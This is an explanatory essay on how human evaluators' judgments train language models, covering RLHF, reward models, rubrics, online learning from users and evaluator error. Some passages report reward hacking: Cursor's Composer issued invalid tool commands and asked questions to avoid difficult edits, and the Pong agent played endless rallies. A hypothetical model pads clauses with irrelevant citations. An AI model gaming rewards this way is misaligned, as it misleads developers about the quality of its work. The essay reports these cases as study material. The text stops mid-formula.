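# Why improving AI systems depends on people who can judge and correct their output

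## What human evaluators do, and why their skill is said to matter

Human evaluators compare, grade or correct what an AI system produces, or write the criteria that others use to grade it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgments to train the models, so judgments on a few thousand answers change how a model answers millions of later requests. Crowdworkers with no special qualifications did much of this work in the early 2020s and still do some of it. Developers now also recruit lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers, because they want models to do the work of those professions and need people who can tell whether a legal document or a diagnosis is good.

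### Pre-training and post-training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next word in a vast body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model picks up a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, but it still only continues text. Given a request for a contract clause, it might produce the clause, more requests, or a forum thread about contracts, because all of these follow such requests somewhere on the web. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the model also tends to reproduce the harmful and biased speech in its training text.

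The stages that come afterwards, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour through examples, judgments and rewards. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes their purpose as getting models to follow instructions, specialise in tasks and behave helpfully. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three kinds of training.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on requests paired with good answers. The model learns to produce such answers by predicting the next word, as before.

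Preference tuning uses people's choices between answers. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne breaks into four steps. First, evaluators rank several outputs to the same request. The developer then combines the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score a new output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a later method that *Large Language Models* (2026) also covers, trains the language model directly on the answers people preferred and rejected, without a reward model.

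In training on verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers instead. It might run a unit test to see whether code works correctly, check a proof, or record the result of a game. No evaluator grades the individual answers, though somebody had to write the test.

Automatic checks took hold first in programming. Josh Dzieza described what followed in a March 2026 article for The Verge and New York Magazine, which beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes at length. Grades from human contractors had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be much use. Code was the exception, because a computer can check whether it works and the model can learn by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies set out to create some by paying professionals billions of dollars to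 write down what good work in their fields looks like.

### The work itself

Suppose a software supplier wants a contract clause, under English law, that limits what it must pay a customer if something goes wrong. A model drafts one that caps all the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The draft is short and reads well, but it has a defect that most laypeople would miss. An English business cannot limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence, so a competent drafter makes an exception for it. A lawyer working as an evaluator might encounter this clause in five ways.

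An evaluator might write the answer herself, as an example for instruction tuning. According to Lambert, early post-training relied heavily on carefully written human answers, but more of the effort now goes into writing the requests, which determine the range of topics a model trains on, and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS on pay for this work, describes experts who write legal questions and clinical cases hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answers.

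More often she makes a preference comparison, in which she sees two drafts of the clause side by side and picks the better one. She may mark her preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce her rating to a choice between A and B before training the reward model on it. The usual justification, which Lambert repeats, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. For the liability clause, that is true only if she knows about the negligence rule; an evaluator who doesn't will probably pick the tidier draft. The draft she picks may also be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

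Correcting a model's output is more demanding than choosing between two drafts. The evaluator has to find the error without a second draft for comparison and then write the correction, which shows the developer where the error is and what should replace it. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic digest of press reports, compares this to a law professor reviewing a model's memo as if a junior lawyer had written it. The same article describes a speech and language consultant whose corrections the model learned from so quickly that within weeks it needed much less help from her.

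She might also write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For the clause, it could give 5 points for clearly stating the cap and 8 for the exception for negligence, and subtract 6 for citing a statute that does not exist. The model's draft would earn 5 of a possible 13 points on this hypothetical rubric. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal test tasks, also computes a score by adding up the points of every criterion that an answer triggers. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, uses negative points only for faults. Real rubrics are longer than this example, and the document-drafting tasks in *PLawBench* (2026) have about 23 items each. People with less training can apply the finished rubric, and so can an AI judge, a model that a developer uses to grade the output of models. An hour of the lawyer's work can then help grade thousands of drafts, but anything she forgot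 to include will be missing from the grading of all of them.

Finally, she might test a finished system, and her verdict decides whether the developer releases it and what gets fixed first. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work, starting from a freely available one. Specialists supplied data where the existing training material was thin, people tested the results, and the team tuned some of its automatic tests to agree with human judgments as closely as possible. That tuning treats the human judgments as ground truth, the correct answers against which other judgments are checked. The whole development cost about $40 million, including the specialists' pay.

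The market for this labour is now sizeable, and middlemen run most of it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge and Outlier among the firms that place credentialed professionals with AI developers. Mercor paid out about $2 million a day in January, according to Fortune (2026), and more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors by August, according to a New York Times article that ran in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The August figure is about $133 per contractor per day, little more than an hour's work at Mercor's advertised average rate of $111, so for many of them this must be a side job. Dagens PS reports that lawyers on the platform are offered $60 to $150 an hour, against an average of $31 for people who train AI systems generally. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* relays a Bloomberg report of $400 for a civil rights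 attorney.

Such prices are decent evidence that developers believe skilled judgment improves their models, but it is hard to tell from them how much it helps. The companies publish little that would answer that question. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data used in the latest models comes from people and how much from machines.

### Al-Dahle's argument

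In a guest opinion piece for VentureBeat in May 2026, Airbnb's chief technology officer, Ahmad Al-Dahle, argued that the supply of people who can judge and correct AI output is at risk. He led generative AI at Meta, including the team behind its Llama models, according to his VentureBeat author page. His piece is an argument and reports no experiment.

The argument is that AI systems can keep improving at knowledge work only if they have a reliable way to improve themselves or human evaluators who can catch errors and give good feedback. Self-improvement works for Go, where the rules never change and every game ends in a win or a loss. Law and medicine lack both conditions. Statutes and their interpretation change, so a legal strategy that worked in 2022 may fail today, and it can take years to learn whether a diagnosis was right. These fields therefore need human evaluators. But on this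 account, experts develop their judgment through entry-level work such as document review and first-pass research, which is what companies automated first. Each firm's saving is sensible on its own, but together these savings can cause a field to wither without anyone deciding to abolish its expertise, even while models trained on its past work keep scoring well on benchmarks.

Al-Dahle expects the reply that rubrics can stand in for experts. He grants that rubrics reduce the need for experts, but objects that a rubric covers only what its writer knew to measure. A lawyer who left the negligence exception off her rubric would help train a model to draft defective clauses that get full marks. He adds that part of an expert's knowledge is a sense that something is wrong, which comes before any reason she could write down. He accepts that the gains in capability are real, and he is not asking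 anyone to slow down. He also concedes that researchers may yet find a way to do without human judgment, but denies that they have found one so far.

Most post-training combines human and machine judgment. People write criteria that machines then apply, and the Thomson team used AI judges as well as specialists. The practical questions are how much skilled judgment a given improvement takes, and whether that amount is falling faster than the supply of people who can provide it. With a company paying evaluators $4 million a day, his complaint that the industry gives them "almost no thought" seems too broad. A narrower version holds, because the money buys skills that people mostly learned at the expense of law firms, hospitals and universities, and covers little of that training.

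Taken apart, the argument rests on three claims that evidence could bear out or refute.

1. Skilled judgment is needed. If so, models trained on experts' verdicts should do better in the expert's field than models trained on laymen's, and evaluators' mistakes should leave traces in the finished model.
2. The substitutes are incomplete. Automatic tests, AI judges and rubrics would have to fall short in work without a clear right answer. So would scalable oversight, the collective name for methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided.
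3. The skill is declining. The most direct measure is the detection rate, the share of real errors in a model's output that an evaluator notices.

A low detection rate can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. A lawyer who once knew how to check a liability clause may have lost the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A younger colleague may never have learned it, because a machine did the tasks that would have taught him. Or both may know how to check the clause but approve the draft because a computer produced it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

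Al-Dahle's conclusion follows only if all three claims are true. If tests and AI judges turn out to be good enough for contract law, a decline in lawyers' skill would hurt their clients but would not slow the models' improvement. Improvement may not slow either if skill is declining on average but a few thousand excellent lawyers remain willing to evaluate the models' output.

### People as evidence and people as authority

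In all of this, the evaluator's role is to detect errors. Developers also have other reasons for using human evaluators, and Coyne, of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three that the technical literature tends to conflate.

In what he calls the extension model, evaluators stand in for the system's designers and answer as the designers would if they had the time. OpenAI's researchers took this view of the evaluators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for the evaluator job who agreed with their judgments less than 75% of the time. Designers who think of evaluators this way have no reason to defer to one who disagrees with them.

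On the evidence model, an evaluator's judgment matters because she may know something the developer doesn't. It counts for its content and how likely it is to be true. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. On the authority model, a judgment counts because of who gives it. The evaluators resemble a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decision binds the developer even if the developer would have chosen otherwise. His example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That question has a factual side, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether the model declines.

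A single contract clause can raise both kinds of question. Statutes and judgments provide evidence about whether a court would enforce the liability cap. But reasonable lawyers disagree about whether a model should by default draft as hard in its user's favour as the law allows or aim for terms the other side would readily sign, and no statute settles the question. By Coyne's criteria, the designers or a representative body should make that choice, and an expert's vote on it should carry no extra weight.

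The distinction between evidence and authority affects whether AI could replace human evaluators, although Coyne does not pursue this point. Developers who consult an evaluator as evidence have reason to ask her only as long as she is a good source. If an AI judge could tell enforceable clauses from unenforceable ones more reliably than she does, they would no longer have that reason. Authority is harder to transfer to a machine. A machine that predicted a representative panel's decisions perfectly would be excellent evidence of what the panel wants, but it would still lack the panel's standing to decide.

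Machines can still take over some of the work. In Collective Constitutional AI, a method Coyne discusses, an outside body chosen to be representative picks the principles, and a model applies them to individual outputs. The body keeps less authority when its principles leave more to the model's interpretation, as a broad word like "harmful" does.

The two roles also call for different people. Evidence about law or medicine has to come from people who know the subject. A panel's authority, on Coyne's account, comes from being a fair sample of the public, and choosing its members for their expertise would undermine that authority. The decline that Al-Dahle fears therefore mainly threatens people's role as a source of evidence, though a panel that didn't know what a liability cap does could hardly make a sensible choice about one.

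Airbnb's *Eval-driven development*, an account of how its engineers test AI products, recommends using three to five well-calibrated AI judges, each checking one aspect of correctness. It also recommends having one person make the final call when the team disagrees about what counts as good. That person speaks for Airbnb rather than the public, so the arrangement is closer to an extension of the company's judgment than to a legislature.

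## How human judgments change a model

A lawyer who picks one draft of a liability clause over another tells the developer only that one is better than the other. To train a model, the developer needs a score for any draft, including drafts no lawyer has read. In RLHF, the reward model supplies that score.

### The loop, from backflips to InstructGPT

The method took its modern form before today's chatbots existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. They wanted a way to teach tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it, such as making a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip.

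Three processes ran at the same time. The agent, the program that controlled the robot or played the game, acted and was trained to earn more of the reward that a second model predicted. A person viewed pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The second model, called the reward model, was trained to fit the choices made so far. The contractors had read a sentence or two about each task and took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true scores. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The researchers taught the backflip themselves, making 900 comparisons in under an hour.

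People saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. Labour was that cheap because the work, such as judging whether a robot had landed on its foot, took no special knowledge.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had already pre-trained, to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as evaluators.

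1. The team collected requests. Most came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and the evaluators wrote others.
2. Evaluators wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This gave a starting model that could follow instructions.
3. For about 33,000 requests, the team sampled between four and nine outputs each and had an evaluator rank them. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking yields far more data per request than a single choice between two.
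4. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons.
5. The language model answered about 31,000 requests that came with no human answers or rankings, and training adjusted it to score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.
6. The team could then sample outputs from the improved model, have evaluators rank those, and go round again from the third step.

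Evaluators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In a second group, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, the figure was 77.3%. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by evaluators whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other evaluators. A reward model's prediction therefore matched an evaluator's choice about as often as another evaluator's choice did.

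The effect on the model was large. Evaluators preferred the outputs of the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should have used only a supplied text, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. The people who judged most of these outputs had also supplied the training data, which might have biased the results in InstructGPT's favor, but a second group who had supplied none of the data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

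### From choices to scores

The fourth step rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the evaluator has a 50% chance of choosing either output. If A scores one point higher, the chance of choosing A is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

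Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose 100 lawyers compare two drafts of the liability clause, and 73 prefer draft A, which has the negligence exception, while the other 27 prefer the tidier draft B. The score gap between the drafts that makes these votes most probable is ln(73/27), the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.0.

In training, the reward model reaches that figure by trial and adjustment. Each vote has a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, and the average across all votes is 0.58. The 27 people who voted for B keep the gap from growing, because widening it to 3 would cut the loss for each A vote to 0.05 but raise it to 3.05 for each B vote, increasing the average to 0.86.

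The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of 103 and 102, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in a statistical survey of RLHF. OpenAI's team therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the answers the evaluators had written themselves averaged zero. A high score means only that a clause ranks above others, not that it is enforceable.

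The formula also puts every output on a single scale of quality and treats disagreement as noise. The fitted gap is 1.0 whether the 27 lawyers read carelessly or share a considered view that short clauses are better.

No developer would routinely collect 100 verdicts on one pair, and OpenAI had only 40 evaluators. Training the reward model instead averages verdicts across pairs. The reward model is a language model modified to return a single number, and it uses the same parameters to score every output. A verdict on one liability clause, whether right or mistaken, therefore also shifts the scores of similar clauses.

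OpenAI's agreement rate measures how often two evaluators make the same choice, not the share of votes an answer receives, as in this example. If 73% of lawyers prefer A, two lawyers picked at random will agree only about 61% of the time, because they agree when both pick A or both pick B (0.73² + 0.27²). If every pair of answers is equally close, an agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to a split of roughly 84 to 16. So InstructGPT's evaluators were less divided than they would be in a 73 to 27 split.

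Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person chooses at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. The reward model therefore never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence, so one mistake on an easy pair can't distort the scores much.

### Training the model against the score

In the fifth step the developer adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

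- x is a request from the collection, and y is an output that the model in training produces for it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that output.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y as a response to x.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to the same output.
- β is a positive number, set by the developer, that fixes the strength of the penalty.

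The average is over requests and the outputs that the model in training produces. If the model is now ten times as likely to write a certain draft as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3 and the draft loses 2.3β points. An output whose probability hasn't changed loses nothing. The average of the logarithm over outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

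Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that without the penalty, the language model can drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, raising its scores without improving its outputs.

The same 73 votes can give the model a mild preference or an almost invariable one, depending on the β the developer chooses. The objective has an exact mathematical solution, although real training only approximates it. In that solution, the odds of writing A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β). Suppose the starting model wrote the two drafts of the liability clause equally often, and the reward gap is 1.0. With β at 1, the trained model writes draft A 73% of the time, which matches the lawyers' vote. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never writes draft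 B.

Training on human preferences lowered the model's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, OpenAI's team added another term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting text of the kind it had seen in pre-training. This recovered much of the loss without making evaluators like the outputs less.

Direct preference optimization uses the same solution in reverse and needs no separate reward model. If the best model for a given reward has a known form, a developer can calculate a reward from the model. That reward is β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the request and cancels out in a comparison of two answers to it. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training rule that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.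 The method is simpler to run, but it needs the same human choices. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of pairs, even as the model changes during training.

### What a correction adds

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning in post-training, compares the method to a sculptor. The method reshapes attempts that a model already makes, but it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. If the starting model always leaves the negligence exception out of its liability clauses, comparing its drafts will not teach it to include the exception, so somebody has to supply a draft that does.

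Suppose a lawyer corrects a model's draft by adding a sentence that states a missing exception. The developer can use her correction in two ways.

The first way to use the correction is as an example for the model to imitate. The developer pairs the request with the corrected clause for instruction tuning, as OpenAI did with its evaluators' written answers. This makes the model more likely to include the missing sentence, but it also trains the model on every other word of the clause, most of which it had already written and would have written again.

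The edit can also be used as a preference comparison in which the edited version beats the original. The edit implies the preference, so no evaluator has to make a separate choice. Lambert explains that imitation pushes the model towards one particular answer, while preference training also shows it what to avoid. Here the two versions are identical except for the added sentence, so only that sentence can explain the preference. Comparing two independent drafts, which differ in dozens of ways, isolates the error much less precisely.

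These pairs may lead a reward model to favour length, because many corrections add text and the better version therefore tends to be longer. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF. The pairs also don't show how serious each error was. Unless the developer asks for more information, a lawyer produces one pair whether they fix a comma or make an unenforceable clause enforceable.

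### Why judgments go stale

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all their comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training. The agents did badly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, a table tennis video game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

A program that read the game's true score made the comparisons in this test, so they contained no evaluator mistakes. But the clips showed the clumsy play of an agent early in training. Once the agent improved, it reached situations that none of the clips had covered, where the reward model's predictions were unreliable. Training steers the agent towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour whose predicted reward is wrongly high.

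The same can happen with contract clauses. Suppose evaluators have compared short drafts, and the ones that cited the relevant statute were usually careful work. The reward model learns to score such citations highly. After some training, the language model cites three statutes in every clause, one of them irrelevant. No evaluator has seen a draft like that, so the reward model has no data showing that it is worse. The evaluators' judgments are still correct for the drafts they compared, but they don't cover what the model now writes.

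The remedy is to sample from the current model and ask people again. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial on the theory, distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of judgments, from online RLHF, in which developers collect new judgments during training. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate at which they gathered comparisons each time the agent's total experience doubled. OpenAI's team collected new judgments on its latest models less often than the description of its loop suggests. Most of its comparisons involved outputs of models trained only on written answers, though some involved outputs of models already trained with reinforcement learning.

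The penalty in the RLHF objective partly makes up for missing judgments, since it keeps the model near the kind of output that people have judged. But a strong penalty also limits how much the model can improve, so a developer who wants a large improvement from human preferences has reason to keep paying evaluators. Their work probably gets harder. By the third or fourth round the obvious errors are gone, and evaluators have to find errors that earlier evaluators missed or that the model has only just begun to make.

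### Learning from a product's users

Users of a deployed product supply fresh judgments at almost no cost. A chatbot's users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggested line of code, and may edit it afterwards. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub judges a new model for its programming assistant, Copilot, partly by the number of accepted and retained characters, which rose by 20%. Counting retained characters reflects what users do after accepting a suggestion, so code they later delete doesn't count in full.

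The code editor Cursor trains its Tab model directly on its users' reactions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain the reward with a simplified example. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Because the reward comes directly from users' reactions, the system doesn't need a reward model to imitate them.

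The mathematics of the method requires suggestions from the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new reactions. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours when the article appeared. Cursor handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave it plenty of reactions.

The company reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions as they had with the old model (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they would reject. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the model wrote better code.

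Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

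The article describes two problems in Composer's training. Composer issues commands to tools, such as reading a file, and the team at first discarded every example with an invalid command. Invalid commands therefore never earned a negative reward, and the model learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers then began counting these commands as failures. In the second case, the reward depended partly on the model's edits. A difficult edit risked lowering the reward, but a clarifying question did not, so the model began asking questions instead of making difficult edits. The engineers noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

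Users can in some ways judge a model's output better than paid evaluators, because they know what they wanted and have to use the result. But their feedback reflects only what they notice. If a programmer accepts a function with a security hole, training on that choice rewards the model for writing insecure code. This kind of training depends on the skill of users, whom the developer has not screened.

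### How the loop has changed since 2022

Current pipelines still include the InstructGPT loop, but it no longer dominates them. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert says that preference tuning now mainly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and improves capability less. *What Broke & Why* adds that developers often skip it altogether when they train models to reason or carry out tasks with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert's textbook, preference tuning shapes taste well and correctness poorly. That is probably too strong as a general rule, because InstructGPT invented facts much less often than GPT-3, although its training on human-written answers may explain part of the improvement.

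The scores now come from more sources. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of errors in training rewards, lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as sources of reward for reinforcement learning. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores with the results of small programs for the same request, and cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large developers use similar mixtures. For a liability clause, a program could check the draft's length against a word limit, and an AI judge could apply a lawyer's rubric to its substance.

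Preference data has changed too, because machines now do much of the comparing. The best-documented example is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a family of reward models from 40 million preference pairs. They took the pairs from public collections. Many pairs already had labels of doubtful quality, and the team tried to find and correct the bad labels without having people read every pair.

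The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People checked a small portion under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult AI models but had to reach the final verdict themselves. These verdicts were called gold labels. Language models, given similar gold-labelled pairs as examples, labelled a larger portion to produce silver labels. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Where its predictions differed from the gold labels, or matched them with low confidence, the team looked for similar pairs to label in the next round.

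The second stage involved no human review. The team used the reward model from the first stage, and another trained only on human-verified labels, to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Language models settled cases where the reward model disagreed with the existing label. About 26 million pairs were kept. The best reward model trained on them has 8 billion parameters. It averaged 85.8 on seven sets of test comparisons, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so evidently many of the rejected labels had been backwards.

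Liu and colleagues also tested what the people had contributed, using only the first round because repeating all eight would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold examples increased the gain from their filtering by 0.9 points, so part of the human contribution carried over to them.

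A further test varied how the people worked. When evaluators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points, less than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the batches of data being compared. The gain rose to 1.1 points with notes on the type of task and what a good answer would need, and to 3.2 points with the full rules, search engines and AI assistance. The same people did the labelling each time, so the improvement came from the information and tools they had and the care the rules required.

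## What evaluators' mistakes do to a model

Good instructions and a search engine reduce evaluators' mistakes but don't eliminate them. The harm from the remaining mistakes depends mostly on whether evaluators tend to err in the same way. Random mistakes slow the reward model's learning, but the developer can compensate by collecting more judgments. When most evaluators miss the same error, however, training teaches the model to make that error, and more judgments from the same people reinforce it.

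### Random mistakes

Of the 100 lawyers who compared two drafts of a liability clause, 73 preferred draft A, which has the negligence exception. Suppose each had a 10% chance of clicking the wrong button. On average, draft A would then get 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or 68.4% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of 0.77, compared with about 1.0 without the slips. Draft A still comes out ahead, and would at any slip rate below 50%, because random slips only pull the vote towards an even split.

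To be as sure as before that A is the favourite, the developer needs about 1.7 times as many verdicts if 10% of them are slips, and nearly eight times as many if 30% are. Slips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. Even if every lawyer preferred A, it would get only 90% of the votes if 10% were slips. That corresponds to a gap of 2.2, so a disastrous draft can't score much lower than a poor one. A developer who can estimate the slip rate can include it in the formula and recover the original gap, much as Christiano and colleagues allowed for random choices.

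### Mistakes that point the same way

Now suppose evaluators compare a plain, correct answer with a fluent answer that contains an error. An evaluator notices the error with probability s, her detection rate, and then always picks the correct answer. If she misses the error, she goes by the writing, and picks the correct answer only 30% of the time. The correct answer therefore wins with probability

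s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.7s

These numbers are illustrative, and the 30% doesn't come from any experiment. The table uses them to calculate the results for a trained model, assuming the starting model gave the two answers equally often and the penalty for drifting from it is weak (β = 0.1).

| Detection rate | Correct answer wins | Reward gap in its favour | How often the trained model gives it |
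|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.94 | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

The correct answer wins half the time when evaluators notice 2/7 of these errors, or about 29%. If they notice fewer, training rewards the error. Training the model to maximize the score exaggerates small majorities, so the model ends up nearly always right if evaluators notice 40% of the errors but nearly always wrong if they notice 20%.

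Extra labels don't help below the threshold. At a detection rate of 20%, the correct answer has about a one in ten chance of winning a majority of 100 verdicts, and less than a one in 10,000 chance of winning a majority of 1,000.

The threshold also depends on how well the wrong answer is written. If evaluators who missed the error chose at random, any detection rate above zero would be enough to give the correct answer a majority. If only 10% of them picked the correct answer, because the wrong one was much better written, the threshold would rise to 44%. A detection rate that is high enough for a model that writes clumsily may therefore be too low for one that writes well.

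When evaluators differ in skill, the group's average detection rate determines what the model learns. If one lawyer notices 90% of errors and four laypeople each notice 10%, the average is 26%. The correct answer then wins only 48% of their votes, so the model learns to favor the incorrect one.

In real training, however, what a reward model learns from clauses where evaluators noticed a missing exception may carry over to clauses where they overlooked one.

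### Over-optimisation

Even when evaluators make no mistakes, a reward model scores some outputs too highly, and training steers the language model towards them. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and consider it an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

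The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people track the quality of outputs throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of outputs and always chose the output it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score.

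They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

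- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d)

Here a sets how fast the score improves at the start, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-n sampling, the gain is largest at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per request, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

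Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did hardly better than chance. The RLHF objective's penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, developers still have to find out when to stop training, and outside an experiment they have no gold score to guide them.

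The distinction between random and systematic error matters here too. Suppose the small model's score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises less than the small model's score, but it always rises. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, the gold score rises half as much. Since the measured gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that such noise can't be the whole explanation. Either the noise had a different distribution, or the errors had some other structure that training could exploit.

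The experiment also leaves out mistakes by evaluators, because its gold model was right by definition and real evaluators can be wrong. The curves describe how far a reward model departs from the judgments it was trained to predict. Any errors in those judgments are additional.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to training without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and reported that direct preference optimization and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. Correcting for the known bias towards long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

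Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their account, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

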